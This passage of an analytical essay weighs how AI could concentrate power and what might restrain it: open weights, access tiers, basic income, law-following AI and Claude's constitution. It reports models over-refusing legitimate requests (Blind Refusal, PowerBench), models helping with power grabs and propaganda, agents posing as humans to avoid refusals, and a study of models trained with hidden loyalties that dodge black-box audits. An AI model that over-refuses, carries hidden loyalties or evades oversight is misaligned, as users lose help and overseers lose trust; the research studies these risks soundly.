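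This uncertainty is a stronger reason for caution with open weights than with hosted models. If a company discovers that its hosted model is helping someone make a weapon, it can block that person, change the model or switch it off. It can also monitor how the model is used. Anthropic runs every action by agents on its internal platform through a monitor before the agent carries it out. According to Mint, the monitor analysed over a billion decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total.

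Someone running downloaded weights can leave out the monitor and retrain the model. Forethought warns that any such retraining could produce a model that ignores its original rules. A developer that regretted publishing a model could delete its own copy and ask others to do the same, but it couldn't force them to.

Advocates of open weights reply that we should judge a new release by how much harm it adds. If criminals can already download a model that is almost as good, withholding another one mainly hurts honest users. This argument makes publishing a model much easier to defend once similar ones are available, but it doesn't support the first release of a new dangerous ability. Developers can also use it to raise the danger in small steps, since each can point to the release just before its own.

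A sensible compromise is for developers to host a new model for some time before publishing its weights, so they can look for dangerous abilities while they can still withdraw it. People would get their own copies a few months late, which wouldn't matter much in ordinary times but could matter a great deal during an intelligence explosion.

### When spreading AI helps attackers or defenders

Whether wide access makes people safer depends on who gets it first, how quickly defenders can use what they learn, and whether others can copy a successful defence.

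Software is probably the most favourable case for defenders. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws and one AI search finds each of them with a probability of 90%. If the searches are independent and the developer runs three before releasing the program, an average of

100 × 0.1³ = 0.1

flaws will remain. If the searches aren't independent because the AI always misses the same flaws, an attacker with the same AI will probably miss them too. The developer can also copy one repair to every computer that runs the program.

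But defenders have to get the AI before attackers do, and then install the repairs. Mozilla has repaired many of the flaws that GPT-6 Cyber found, and most browsers update themselves. A hospital, though, may be unable to replace the software in an old scanner, and a power station may not want to shut down to install an update. Publishing a strong hacking model before these organisations were ready would help attackers, even if it made software safer in the long run.

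Biological attacks are harder to defend against, because nobody can send a repair to eight billion immune systems. People have to develop a vaccine, test it, manufacture it and persuade others to take it, while a contagious virus copies itself. Since an attacker also needs to succeed only once, giving everyone an equally good AI biology assistant might help attackers more than defenders.

General protections such as cleaner air can help even if they are far from perfect. If each infected person infects three others, the tenth round of infection contains 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, new cases for each original one. If cleaner air halves the spread, the tenth round contains 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. The outbreak is still growing, but people have much longer to develop a vaccine. This is a strong argument for Buterin's approach, which doesn't require anyone to publish a dangerous model.

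In a physical fight, spreading AI may make much less difference than people expect, because copying a model doesn't copy a factory. In a simple theory of combat by the engineer Frederick Lanchester, the strength of a force is proportional to its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers. If 1,000 drones fight 100 equally good ones, the larger side wins with about

√(1,000² − 100²) ≈ 995

drones left. The smaller side would need drones more than 100 times as good to win. So if both a government and its opponents had the same AI, the side with more factories would still have an enormous advantage.

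Real fights are often less lopsided than the theory predicts. Guerrillas hide, choose when to attack and avoid the open battle that the theory assumes. A cheap drone can also destroy a very expensive tank. AI could help guerrillas do all of this better, but it could also help the government find them.

### How developers restrict access now

OpenAI restricts access to its models' hacking abilities through a programme called Daybreak. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* reports that approved organisations in the Daybreak Blue tier get general models adapted for defensive work, such as analysing malware and checking repairs. Those in Daybreak Red get models trained specifically to find flaws and prove that an attack would work.

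What the models will do depends heavily on the customer's tier, according to OpenAI figures that TechRadar reported in *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* but could not verify. On a set of security requests, GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% for ordinary users and 2% for Blue customers. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built on the same model for Red customers, complied with 95%. The 2% seems very low for a tier meant to help people find flaws, so most of the requests may have been riskier ones. Still, two customers using basically the same model can have very different powers.

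OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to vetted Daybreak organisations first and to paying users later (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*). GPT-6 Cyber went first to selected Red customers, who normally have to send requests from approved networks. According to Riley, OpenAI planned to extend access to all Red customers within weeks, and to offer more Blue organisations and individual researchers early access to Astra. Google also gave its Gemini 4 Argon model to vetted defenders first, and Anthropic reorganised its cyber programme into three tiers in October.

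The company that builds an AI model doesn't always have the final say over who can use it. Anthropic's Mythos 5 uses the same underlying model as Fable 5, but with some safeguards removed for approved cyber defenders. Two weeks after the June order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to trusted organisations but kept Fable 5 restricted (Constantin, 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*). More than 100 organisations, including many of America's largest companies, were expected to get access.

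*Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model returns with restrictions* (Arora, 2026) reports that the government was worried foreign adversaries would misuse the models. The worry was reasonable, but the government didn't explain how it chose the approved organisations. The Coffman Chronicle's *Anthropic Mythos 5 Gets Partial U.S. Approval After Export-Control Dispute* reports that Anthropic argued it hadn't received detailed evidence to justify the shutdown. Sam Altman, who runs Anthropic's rival OpenAI, questioned whether governments should decide which customers get access.

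Somebody has to decide who gets access, and it isn't clear that companies would do it better. Published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal would make the decision less arbitrary, whoever made it. These programmes are also designed to protect computer systems, so they mostly favour security companies and the operators of important infrastructure. An opposition party or a small newspaper might do more to restrain a would-be dictator, but would have trouble qualifying.

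### Public compute and publicly owned models

A government could buy compute for universities, courts, newspapers and other organisations that can't afford much of their own. They wouldn't need to match the organisations they were checking. Suppose a ministry uses AI to make 30,000 decisions, of which 1% are corrupt. An auditor who examines 300 decisions at random has a

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

chance of seeing at least one corrupt decision. The auditor does 1% as much work as the ministry and still has a very good chance of finding something wrong.

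This works only if the auditor can recognise a corrupt decision and has a legal right to see the ministry's records. It also helps much more with checking than with competing. An auditor can learn a lot from a sample, but a company trying to build a better model or an army trying to win a battle can't succeed with 1% of its rival's resources.

Whoever provides public compute can also take it away. If a minister controlled it, journalists investigating that minister might be made to wait longer for access. An independent body with funding fixed for several years would be safer. Better still, some organisations could own their chips outright, so their access would never need renewing.

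Publicly owned models raise the same question about who controls them. Switzerland tried public ownership on a small scale in September 2025, when two public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open-weight model with up to 70 billion parameters. A model like this can give schools and public offices an alternative to commercial suppliers. But Apertus was well behind the frontier, so it couldn't cancel out the advantage of someone with the best private model.

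A public model close to the frontier would cost far more, but catching up seems to take much less compute than leading, so a group of countries might be able to build one. Merging all frontier development into a single government project would be dangerous. Forethought warns that outsiders would struggle to check it for secret loyalties, and that the army and government would depend on one supplier. If a government insists on a central project, Forethought wants courts and legislators to oversee it, and several organisations to be free to sell access to its models.

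Public ownership therefore spreads power only if several independent bodies control the model. A state-owned model controlled by one president would increase that president's power.

### How much leverage access could restore

In the bargaining model, people could demand at most 3 of the country's 1,000 units after automation, because repression had come to cost the elite so little. Open-weight models might make repression costly again by helping people organise secretly and protect their computers. Even then, people could demand at most 5 units, because the elite still wouldn't need their work and a strike would cost it no more than that.

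To get more from the elite, people would have to own something it needed or be able to do it more harm. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *the technology of liberalism* favors the second option, hoping that offensive technology will dominate so that states find it useful to win ordinary people over instead of oppressing them. Orwell made much the same argument about the musket. The argument is right about leverage, but weapons that would let millions of people frighten a government would also let a few of them commit mass murder. Defensive technology gives people less power to hurt anyone, which makes it safer to spread but also leaves them with less bargaining power.

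Wide access is more useful for protecting rights people already have. For example, an opposition party with good AI might find evidence of a rigged election, though it would still need officials who obey the courts.

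## Would guaranteed basic needs protect people who have lost their leverage?

Basic-needs provision would feed people who have no income and no work to sell, which access to AI won't do. Its supporters often want both to keep everyone alive and reasonably comfortable and to keep everyone able to refuse orders and resist the people in charge. A scheme could achieve the first aim very well and do nothing for the second. A decent prison, for example, keeps its inmates fed, housed and healthy, but they still can't refuse much.

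### What a gift of 3% is worth

In the illustrative economy, people could bargain for 30 units before automation, when the country produced 100, but for at most 3 afterwards, when it produced 1,000. If the elite gave them 3% of the new output, they would have 30 units again. Korinek (2024) similarly suggests in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* that a small share of the extra output could compensate workers whose labour had lost its value, so everyone could be better off, though he warns that the politics might be very difficult.

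The 30 units would buy as much as before, but people could enforce at most a tenth of the payment. The other 27 units would depend on the elite continuing to feel generous.

Payments that depend on an elite's generosity can last a long time, but any new ruler could end them. If there is a 5% chance each year that the elite ends the payments for good, the payments will last twenty years on average. The chance that they last fifty years is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%.

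Having a kind AI provide for people wouldn't help much, because people living at its mercy would be dominated however well it treated them. *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, discusses a suggestion by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, that AI systems might one day hand out resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in humans. The essay compares such an AI to a parent and considers it rather close to a benevolent dictator.

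A payment is an enforceable claim if someone other than the payer can force the payer to make it. A pensioner whose government underpays her can go to court, and officials will normally obey the ruling. If they stopped obeying, she would still be legally entitled to her pension, but receiving it would depend on the government's goodwill. So for each proposal, we should ask who could stop the payments and what they would lose by doing so.

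### Income, services and who would pay

Universal basic income is the simplest proposal, because the state only has to send out cash, but it is expensive at today's level of output. Paying every American adult $1,000 a month would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of what the country produces.

Under universal basic services, which researchers at University College London promoted in 2017, the state would instead provide things like housing, food, transport and internet access directly. This would protect people better than cash if prices rose. For example, if AI companies bid up the price of land and electricity, a fixed payment might no longer cover the rent, but someone with a guaranteed flat would still have somewhere to live.

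Providing services instead of cash can give officials more control over people. People can spend cash at any shop, whereas a tenant in a state-owned flat depends on one landlord, who might evict her for organising a protest. On the other hand, people are likely to notice if a government closes a hospital, while it can cut the real value of a cash payment just by letting inflation erode it. Doctors and teachers also have their own reasons to defend the services they work in, at least until machines replace them.

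Someone has to pay for all this, and wages would be a poor thing to tax if machines did nearly all the work. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, survey the alternatives using a simple model in which output is

Y = F(K, G(H, AI)).

Here K is physical capital, including chips and robots, H is human thinking and AI is the work done by AI software. Physical capital needs instructions from a human or an AI to produce anything. As long as some essential thinking still requires people, workers keep a substantial share of income. Once AI can do all the essential thinking, developers can copy the software onto whatever hardware exists, so hardware becomes the limit on production. The share of income going to owners of physical capital then rises towards 100%, while the workers' share falls towards zero.

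The software's share also eventually falls towards zero, because software becomes so abundant. Growiec and colleagues conclude that a "token tax" on the use of AI models might reduce inequality at first but would later become useless, and that governments should tax hardware and other capital instead. This is right if competition makes software cheap, but they deliberately leave market power out of their economic model. A token tax would stay useful for longer if a few companies could keep charging high prices for the best AI models.

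Capital is also much easier to move than workers. Carvalho describes how an AI company could keep its intellectual property in a tax haven and charge its subsidiaries for using it, so that it reported very little profit in the countries where it sold its services. Governments could cooperate to stop this, but each would be tempted to offer a lower tax rate than its neighbours.

Taxes on land and electricity are harder to avoid, because nobody can move land abroad and existing meters can measure electricity use. But natural resources account for less than 5% of income, so taxing them might not raise enough for a long time. A tax on consumption wouldn't discourage investment, but it wouldn't cover whatever AI systems used for purposes other than human consumption, such as building more AI systems.

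Growiec and colleagues also discuss a 2026 plan by Thomas Larsen and others that would require companies to buy a permit before building robots or computing capacity. The state would share the revenue among its citizens. Collecting the money before the hardware exists would avoid much of the evasion.

A payment can also shrink as a share of output without anyone abolishing it. In one of Korinek's scenarios, full automation leads to growth of 18% a year. If the 30 units stayed fixed while output grew at that rate, they would fall from 3% of output to less than 0.6% in ten years. A government could prevent this by tying payments to capital income, but Growiec and colleagues expect capital owners to lobby for slower increases. Owners would probably find this easier than getting the payments abolished, because recipients who still got the same amount as last year would have less reason to protest.

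### Promises made before the money arrives

Companies could also promise the money themselves. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposed that AI developers sign a binding contract to give away part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough could plausibly produce them. The share would rise in bands, like income tax, as profits grew relative to world output.

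Suppose a company promised nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of the profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. If it earned 5% of world output, it would owe

(1% × 0.9%) + (20% × 4%) ≈ 0.81% of world output.

That is over $900 billion a year at today's level of output, but only about $110 per person worldwide. Such a clause could therefore supplement a basic income but not replace one, unless profits were far larger or the money went only to the poorest.

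A company that doubts it will ever earn 5% of world output gives up very little by signing today, and it gains some goodwill with its staff and the public. Once the profits arrived, signing would cost it hundreds of billions of dollars. Getting the promise early is a sensible way around this commitment problem.

The company would still have to keep the promise. It might shift its profits to a business that hadn't signed, or spend so much on data centres that it never reported a windfall. A court could stop this if the contract gave somebody the right to sue, but a company with 5% of the world's output would be an intimidating defendant. The contract would also bind only the companies that signed it, and the most ruthless developer is probably the least likely to sign.

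### Alaska's dividend

Alaska runs the best-known scheme for paying people from a public fund. In 1976 its voters approved a constitutional amendment that put part of the state's oil revenue into a Permanent Fund. The state may invest the fund's capital but not spend it. Since 1982 nearly every resident has received a yearly dividend from the fund's earnings, whether or not they work.

Alaskans are very attached to the dividend. In 1999 the state asked voters whether it could spend some of the fund's earnings on government, and about 83% said no. But oil prices later collapsed, leaving the state with a huge budget deficit. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for that year's dividend, so each person got $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050.

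A serving state senator and two former ones sued, arguing that state law already set the dividend by a formula, so the governor had no power to withhold it. In 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them. Although the constitution protected the fund's capital, the court held that the legislature has to approve the money for the dividend every year, as it does for other spending, and that the governor can veto it.

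In 2018 Alaskans elected a governor, Mike Dunleavy, who had promised to restore the full dividend, but the legislature wouldn't approve it. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, the same as the first one in 1982, when a dollar bought about three times as much.

Walker withheld the money to help close a deficit in a state with no income tax, and it helped pay for public services. The case shows how vulnerable a popular payment can be even when courts work, voters care and nobody wants to oppress anyone. The state has kept the fund's capital intact throughout, because spending it would require another constitutional amendment. The payment would probably be safer if the constitution guaranteed it as well as the fund, though that would protect people only while officials obeyed the constitution.

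### Welfare without political power

The monarchies of the Persian Gulf already give their citizens many of the things that supporters of guaranteed basic needs want. Kuwait's citizens pay no income tax and get free schooling and healthcare, and most of those who work have government jobs. In early 2011, as uprisings spread through the Arab world, Kuwait's emir gave every citizen 1,000 dinars, then worth about $3,600, and more than a year of free basic food. Around the same time, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, jobs and wages, while his government banned demonstrations.

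These citizens are far better off than most people who have lived under an absolute ruler, but the ruler decides what they get. Saudi Arabia cancelled bonuses and allowances for state employees in 2016 and restored them by royal decree seven months later. The restoration suggests that the government still worried about public discontent, and that people without much of a vote had some influence. They had no right to the money, though, and in 2020 the government stopped a monthly cost-of-living allowance and tripled its sales tax.

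A ruler can also decide who counts as a citizen. Kuwait used to have the most powerful elected parliament in the Gulf, but in May 2024 the emir suspended it for up to four years. Since then the government has stripped tens of thousands of people of their citizenship, on which much of this welfare depends. Most of Kuwait's residents are foreign workers who never had citizenship. A "universal" income could similarly exclude immigrants, exiles or anyone the government called a traitor.

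Gulf rulers still need human soldiers and officials, and they remember the uprisings that overthrew other Arab rulers in 2011. The owner of an automated army would have neither reason to be generous. If anything, then, Gulf welfare is more generous than what we should expect from a ruler who no longer needs anyone.

### Would anyone have a reason to pay?

Carvalho claims that elites would have no incentive to fund a basic income. He bases this partly on his view that industrial countries built welfare states to prevent socialist revolution, a threat that AI could remove.

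Carvalho criticises a hopeful vision called "Digital Athens", which he attributes to the economist Erik Brynjolfsson. In this vision, machines could do much of the work, as slaves did in ancient Athens, and give everybody the time for politics and philosophy that citizens had then. Carvalho replies that this assumes democracy would survive the concentration of the economy. Another problem is that Athenian citizens could live off slaves because they controlled them, whereas people on a basic income wouldn't control the machines.

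Companies' need for customers would not force them to give people money to spend, though people often argue that it would. If a company pays $100 in tax to fund a basic income, and the recipients spend all of it on the company's products, the company gets its $100 back but has given away the products. It would do better to keep the products, or to use the same machines to make something its owners wanted.

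But "no incentive" is still too strong. An elite might pay 3% of output out of ordinary decency, or because it did not want to live surrounded by misery. Carvalho doubts that such feelings would last once rich families no longer dealt with anyone else, but this is speculative, since rich people already give money to strangers in countries they have never visited. His argument supports not relying on the elite's goodwill much better than it supports a forecast that nobody will get anything.

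The best reply to Carvalho is that voters can legislate a basic income now, while governments still need their work and taxes, rather than wait for elites to want one. A law that gave citizens a fixed share of the income from AI hardware would cost owners fairly little at first, and the payments would grow with the economy. Carvalho himself urges policymakers to act early, before people know who will gain from AI and before special interests become entrenched.

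But voters may not feel much urgency. He cites a 2023 Pew Research Center report in which 62% of people expected AI to have a major impact on the workforce within twenty years, but only 28% expected an impact on their own job. People who think AI threatens other people's jobs have less reason to demand a guarantee for themselves. A later parliament can also repeal an ordinary law, so legislating early helps only if repeal stays difficult after people have lost their leverage.

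Early legislation also does little for people in countries without major AI companies. If a company's data centres and shareholders are in the United States, voters in Kenya or Bangladesh can tax only what it earns from them. Korinek points out that a national government can compensate its own people who lose out, but that no well-established institution redistributes on a large scale between countries. People in countries like Kenya and Bangladesh, who have the least influence over AI, would therefore also have the weakest claim to its profits.

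### Does security help people resist?

Another reply to Carvalho is that a basic income would itself protect democracy, because people who don't have to worry about the rent are freer to protest, organise and stand up to their boss. This sounds very plausible, since someone who could lose her home if she lost her job has good reason to keep quiet.

The best evidence comes from a large American experiment run by OpenResearch, a non-profit organisation. According to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*, it grew out of Sam Altman's view that people might need a basic income if AI took over their work. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports how it affected people's work. The experiment gave 1,000 low-income people in two states $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions, and gave $50 a month to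 a control group of 2,000. Participants were assigned to the two groups at random. Pathways to Work, an American government review of employment programmes, records that 58% of the participants had jobs, 57% were parents and 32% had a disability.

Vivalt and colleagues found that people who got the larger payments had about $2,000 a year less income than the control group, not counting the payments. Their payments were $11,400 a year larger than the control group's, so they still came out about $9,400 ahead. They spent more, mostly on everyday goods and services. The payments had no significant effect on whether people completed degrees, though younger participants may have pursued more education. Recipients of the larger payments reported greater well-being in the first year, but the difference then disappeared.

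Other trials of basic income have had more favorable results. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a review from the American Enterprise Institute, counted at least 122 American pilots between 2017 and 2025. In the 30 that assigned people at random and published results on employment, the payments raised the share of people in work by 0.8 percentage points on average. But only four of those 30 gave payments to at least 500 people, and chance can distort the results of small trials much more easily, so the OpenResearch result deserves more weight than any one of the small ones.

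A basic income can give people leverage over employers by letting them turn down jobs they would otherwise have had to accept. The fall in work that economists usually treat as a drawback of basic income may therefore be partly a benefit. But if machines could do those jobs, employers would have little use for the workers anyway.

*The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior*, a companion paper on the same experiment, found that the payments had no effect on political participation or engagement. Richer Americans vote more than poorer ones, but the estimates were precise enough to rule out an effect as large as that link would suggest. Recipients' political preferences hardly changed either.

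This is real evidence against the idea that cash turns people into active citizens, but it doesn't test whether cash helps people act when they could lose their income, which matters most here. People need almost no money to vote, so poverty may not be what keeps them at home on election day. It may matter far more to workers considering a three-month strike or a civil servant deciding whether to refuse an illegal order. The participants also knew the money would stop after three years, and people might take more risks if they had a secure income for life.

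The benefits might also take a generation to appear. *Family Income and the Intergenerational Transmission of Voting Behavior* studied unconditional payments to American households and found that they made children from poorer families more likely to vote as adults, but did not affect whether their parents voted. University of Chicago Urban Labs' *ORUS Initial Findings* (2024) notes that the first results from the OpenResearch trial cover neither long-term outcomes nor benefits to children. If a basic income took twenty years to strengthen democracy and AI took most jobs within ten, the benefit would come too late to help people keep what leverage they had.

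Even for strikes and protests, a guaranteed income helps only if the payments continue while people resist. A union's strike fund works because the employer doesn't control it. A basic income paid by the government would make many people much freer to defy an employer, a landlord or a violent husband, but they couldn't count on it if they defied the government.

### Owning a share

People might be safer if they owned some of the capital instead of receiving a payment from those who did. Growiec and colleagues call this universal basic capital. They describe a proposal by Mark Garman that would make large companies transfer part of their shares to a public fund, which would issue equal "supershares" to everyone. Each company's contribution could depend on its sales in the country, to discourage companies from moving abroad.

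In their model, a government could reach the same distribution of income by taxing capital or by spreading its ownership. Taxing income from capital at 100% and dividing the money equally would give everyone the same income as owning equal shares. But under the tax, a narrow group would still own the machines and decide what they did. That group would also have a strong incentive to hide its profits and campaign against the payments. So ownership matters much more for leverage than for income.

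Ownership is also harder to revoke than a transfer. A government can end a transfer by no longer paying it, but to end people's ownership it has to confiscate their assets. Confiscation is more conspicuous, and it should alarm rich shareholders, who rely on the same property law.

Governments have nevertheless done it. In 2010 Hungary told about three million members of private pension funds to hand their savings over to the state or lose their future state pension. Nearly all of them complied, and the state took over assets worth about a tenth of the country's annual output. Large investors didn't step in to protect them. A government can evidently threaten small owners without touching big ones, and this threat worked because the fund members also depended on the state for their pensions.

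Poor owners may also sell their capital. In 1992 Russia gave its citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many sold theirs for very little, and a small number of people ended up with most of the valuable companies. Growiec and colleagues therefore want to bar people from transferring their universal capital or accumulating anyone else's.

That rule would keep the income widely spread, but it would also take away some of the power that comes with ownership. Someone who can't sell her shares can't threaten to sell them, and if the public fund votes on her behalf, she has no say in how the companies behave. That influence would pass to the fund's managers, and a minister who controlled a fund with a fifth of every large company could become one of the most powerful people in the country. Citizens would need to elect the managers or vote their own shares for ownership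 to give them power as well as income.

### Something to withhold

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of ownership meant to give people leverage as well as money. It suggests sharing some of the gains from AI by taxing AI services and paying rebates, but warns that a government could later withhold the wealth. It therefore also proposes giving each citizen a unique key to a portion of the country's compute. Only that citizen could switch on their portion or lease it to someone else, and refusing to do so would be like a worker refusing to work.

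This is the most interesting of the proposals because it tries to restore the leverage people would have lost. Suppose citizens held keys to 20% of the compute in the illustrative economy, and output fell in proportion when they withheld it. The elite would lose about 200 units if all citizens withheld their compute, compared with only 5 if workers went on strike.

In the bargaining model, though, the elite would compare the 200 units with the cost of getting around the refusal. If the police could force people to use their keys at a cost of 3, people could still demand at most 3. If nobody could force them, but the elite could replace the locked chips for 50, people could demand up to 50. Their leverage therefore depends largely on how hard it is to break the locks or do without the chips. Hendrycks and colleagues only sketch the idea, but whoever made the locks could presumably make a second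 set of keys. Putting the chips in data centres in several countries, under several operators, would make it harder for one government to seize them all.

The keys would also have to cover new chips. If citizens held keys to 20% of today's chips but to none of the new ones, and computing capacity kept growing about 3.3-fold a year, their share would fall to about 6% after one year and under 2% after two. The law would need to give them a fixed share of all compute, and this would work only if companies couldn't build elsewhere.

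People would still have to act together. A citizen who withheld her key alone would give up her rent with almost no effect on the elite. Software might help by letting people pledge to switch off their share only if, say, a million others did the same. Long leases could prevent this, because someone who had leased out her key for twenty years in return for cash would have nothing left to withhold.

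She also couldn't hold out for long if she lived only on the rent from her key. She would need savings, or a basic income paid by someone other than the people she was refusing.

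## What could bind those who control the strongest AI?

Votes, payments and shares in data centres protect people only if something stops the powerful from cancelling them. The argument's last premise is that nothing will. Disproving it requires a restraint that stops the abuse, that somebody enforces, and that the people it restrains can't easily remove, but many existing restraints are easy to remove.

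### AI that obeys the law

One option is to build the restraint into the AI itself. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that AI agents should be loyal to the people they work for but refuse to break the law for them. They call an agent without this limit an "AI henchman", which would obey the law only to keep its boss out of trouble.

They are especially worried about henchmen in government. An official who breaks the law may risk prison or a lawsuit, which gives him a personal reason to refuse an illegal order. They imagine a prison warden who forges a doctor's note so that a disrespectful prisoner goes without medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. In the United States, the prisoner could probably sue the warden and get damages. If an AI did the same, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the AI isn't a legal person,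 it deceived the staff who withheld the medicine, and some American states are almost immune from lawsuits.

American law keeps most convicted felons out of the FBI and the armed forces. O'Keefe and colleagues want it to keep AI agents out of certain government jobs too, unless someone can demonstrate that the agents rigorously follow the law. They would rather hold AI to the law than to a company's idea of ethics, because elected legislatures make the law and courts can settle disputes about what it means. They are sceptical of banning AI agents from government altogether, because the public would lose useful services, rival countries might use them anyway, and officials may need AI to supervise the AI that companies build.

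This proposal would help most against an open coup. Machines that followed the law should refuse an order like the one in Seoul to drag lawmakers out of parliament. It would help much less against a leader who dismantles the checks on him by legal means, because the machines would follow his new laws too. For a constitutional crisis in which the law is unclear, O'Keefe and colleagues quote a suggestion from the forecast *AI 2027* that military AI could stay out of the dispute and leave it to human soldiers. That would work only if there were still enough human soldiers to affect the outcome.

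An AI that obeys rules can also help a bad ruler. Pattison and Manuali (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, asked 18 configurations of language models for help getting round rules that were unjust, absurd, open to justified exceptions or imposed by an illegitimate authority. The models refused 75.4% of these requests. They usually engaged with the reasons the rule might not deserve obedience, but often refused anyway. A dissident's AI might therefore help enforce the censorship he is trying to escape. Law-following AI could easily have this flaw if it is designed carelessly, but it doesn't have to, since an AI can refuse to commit crimes itself and still discuss a bad law.

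Nobody yet knows how to make the restraint reliable either. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that current training methods often fail, and that a perfectly obedient AI would still act as a henchman if the person controlling it wanted one. Researchers have done little testing for military use, where failure would be worst. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) could cite hardly any other published work that tested language models against the laws of war. One exception, by Mavi and colleagues, gave models unlawful targeting orders and measured how often they refused.

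The legal side is also unfinished. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) identifies the main innovation as giving AI agents legal duties without the rights of a person. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) reports that more than forty scholars discussed the idea in August 2025, but does not say they reached a consensus.

If a legislature required law-following AI, regulators and courts would enforce the requirement, probably against developers, since there are few of them and they can afford to comply. But a government with a loyal majority could repeal the requirement, or quietly order a version of the AI without the restraint. Anyone with the model's weights and enough skill could also try to train the restraint away. It would therefore protect people best against officials who use an AI but can't change it.

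### Rules that companies write for their models

Anthropic has already written a rule against helping people seize power. In January 2026 it published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long description of the values and behaviour it wants from its Claude models. The document says that it plays a crucial role in training. It compares Claude to a soldier who might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, and tells it not to help concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself". *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the *California Law Review*, quotes this passage and calls the constitution the most sophisticated corporate document on AI governance ever published.

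The rule is aimed at the right people, since a company's leaders are among those most able to misuse its AI, but Anthropic also enforces it. Lawfare objects that a real constitution limits rulers to protect the people they govern, and that Anthropic's doesn't set out to do this. Anthropic wrote it mainly for Claude to read. If the company's leaders wanted a model that would help them take power, they could change the constitution and train a new model. They might not even have to change it, because it covers only Anthropic's mainline models and the company has others for specialised uses.

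*Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, a blog essay, argues that it is too early to make the constitution hard to amend, because Anthropic will need to correct its mistakes. That seems right, but easy amendment also makes it easier to change the document for bad purposes. A company could reduce this problem by letting staff revise most of the document freely while requiring an independent body to approve any change to the clauses about power.

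Publishing the constitution still does some good. The University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* reports that Shany, a legal scholar, praises the document's transparency but notes that many parts give broad principles rather than clear rules. Outsiders can compare a model's behaviour with the published text, and an employee ordered to train the model differently can see that something is wrong. This makes the rule harder to remove secretly, but not openly.

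### Do models refuse to help with power grabs?

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones. The test used requests in which the user wanted to gain power without taking it from anyone, to reduce someone else's power without gaining any, or to take power from someone else, which the paper calls power grabbing. In one example, a national archive is about to replace a vote of all its contributors with the decision of a single official, and the user wants to be that official.

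The models refused 3.1% of requests to gain power harmlessly, 14.5% of requests to reduce someone else's power and 23.6% of requests to grab power. They seem to respond to how many people would lose power, since they refused 13.8% of power grabs against one person and 41.3% of those against a whole society. But they still helped with almost three in five of the attempts against a society. They also refused 20.3% of a set of awkward requests unrelated to power, such as explaining how a type of scam works.

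We can't tell from these figures whether a model would help with a coup. The researchers deliberately left out illegal methods, so many of the requests were ones people may legitimately make, and a model that refused them all would be useless to anyone running for office. They also turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which lowered refusal on average in a preliminary check of eight models. Each model answered a single message, so we don't know how it would respond to someone who kept asking or split a plan into innocent-looking parts.

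One model refused only about 1% of all the power-related requests, while another refused about 35%. Such differences matter more for this argument than the averages, because someone refused by one model can try another. A refusal stops him only if every other model good enough for the job also refuses or is unavailable to him.

The models were roughly twice as reluctant, measured in odds, when the user claimed to be an AI agent. This could slow a plotter whose agents seek help from other companies' models. But as Martorell and colleagues point out, it also gives agents an incentive to pose as humans.

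The evidence about propaganda is more direct. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and Neudert, 2026) drew on over 2,100 real operations by authoritarian states to influence public opinion in other countries, and tested whether 17 models would help with such work. Most did at least some of the time, and some made up details more harmful than the claim they had been given. Model refusals are therefore probably best at stopping casual misuse, since a government or company leader with his own copy of a model can remove the refusals.

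### Finding a hidden loyalty

A model secretly loyal to one person could refuse to help anyone else seize power but still help that person do it. To see whether auditors could find such a loyalty, Lamerton and Roger (2026, *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*) trained three small versions of an open-weight model to encourage violence or sabotage that would help a particular politician, but only when the user already held extreme views that favoured him. Otherwise the models behaved normally.

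The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger it. It appeared in at most 1 in 40 conversations where the user didn't hold such views, and at most 1 in 100 where the politician was someone else. An ordinary user would almost certainly never have seen it.

The auditors could talk to the models but couldn't look inside them. They asked about hidden loyalties, supplied the beginnings of incriminating answers and used an automated auditing agent. None of the fixed techniques found anything until the auditors knew which politician to ask about. Even then, direct questioning, the most successful of them, worked at most 17% of the time.

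Checking the training data worked much better. An AI monitor rated samples of 100 conversations for anything worrying. It could pick out the planted ones even when they made up only about 3% of the data, though less precisely than when there were more. Auditors therefore need to see how a company made its model, as well as the finished product. Lamerton and Roger also cite earlier work in which auditors who examined a model's internal workings found hidden objectives that questioning had missed.

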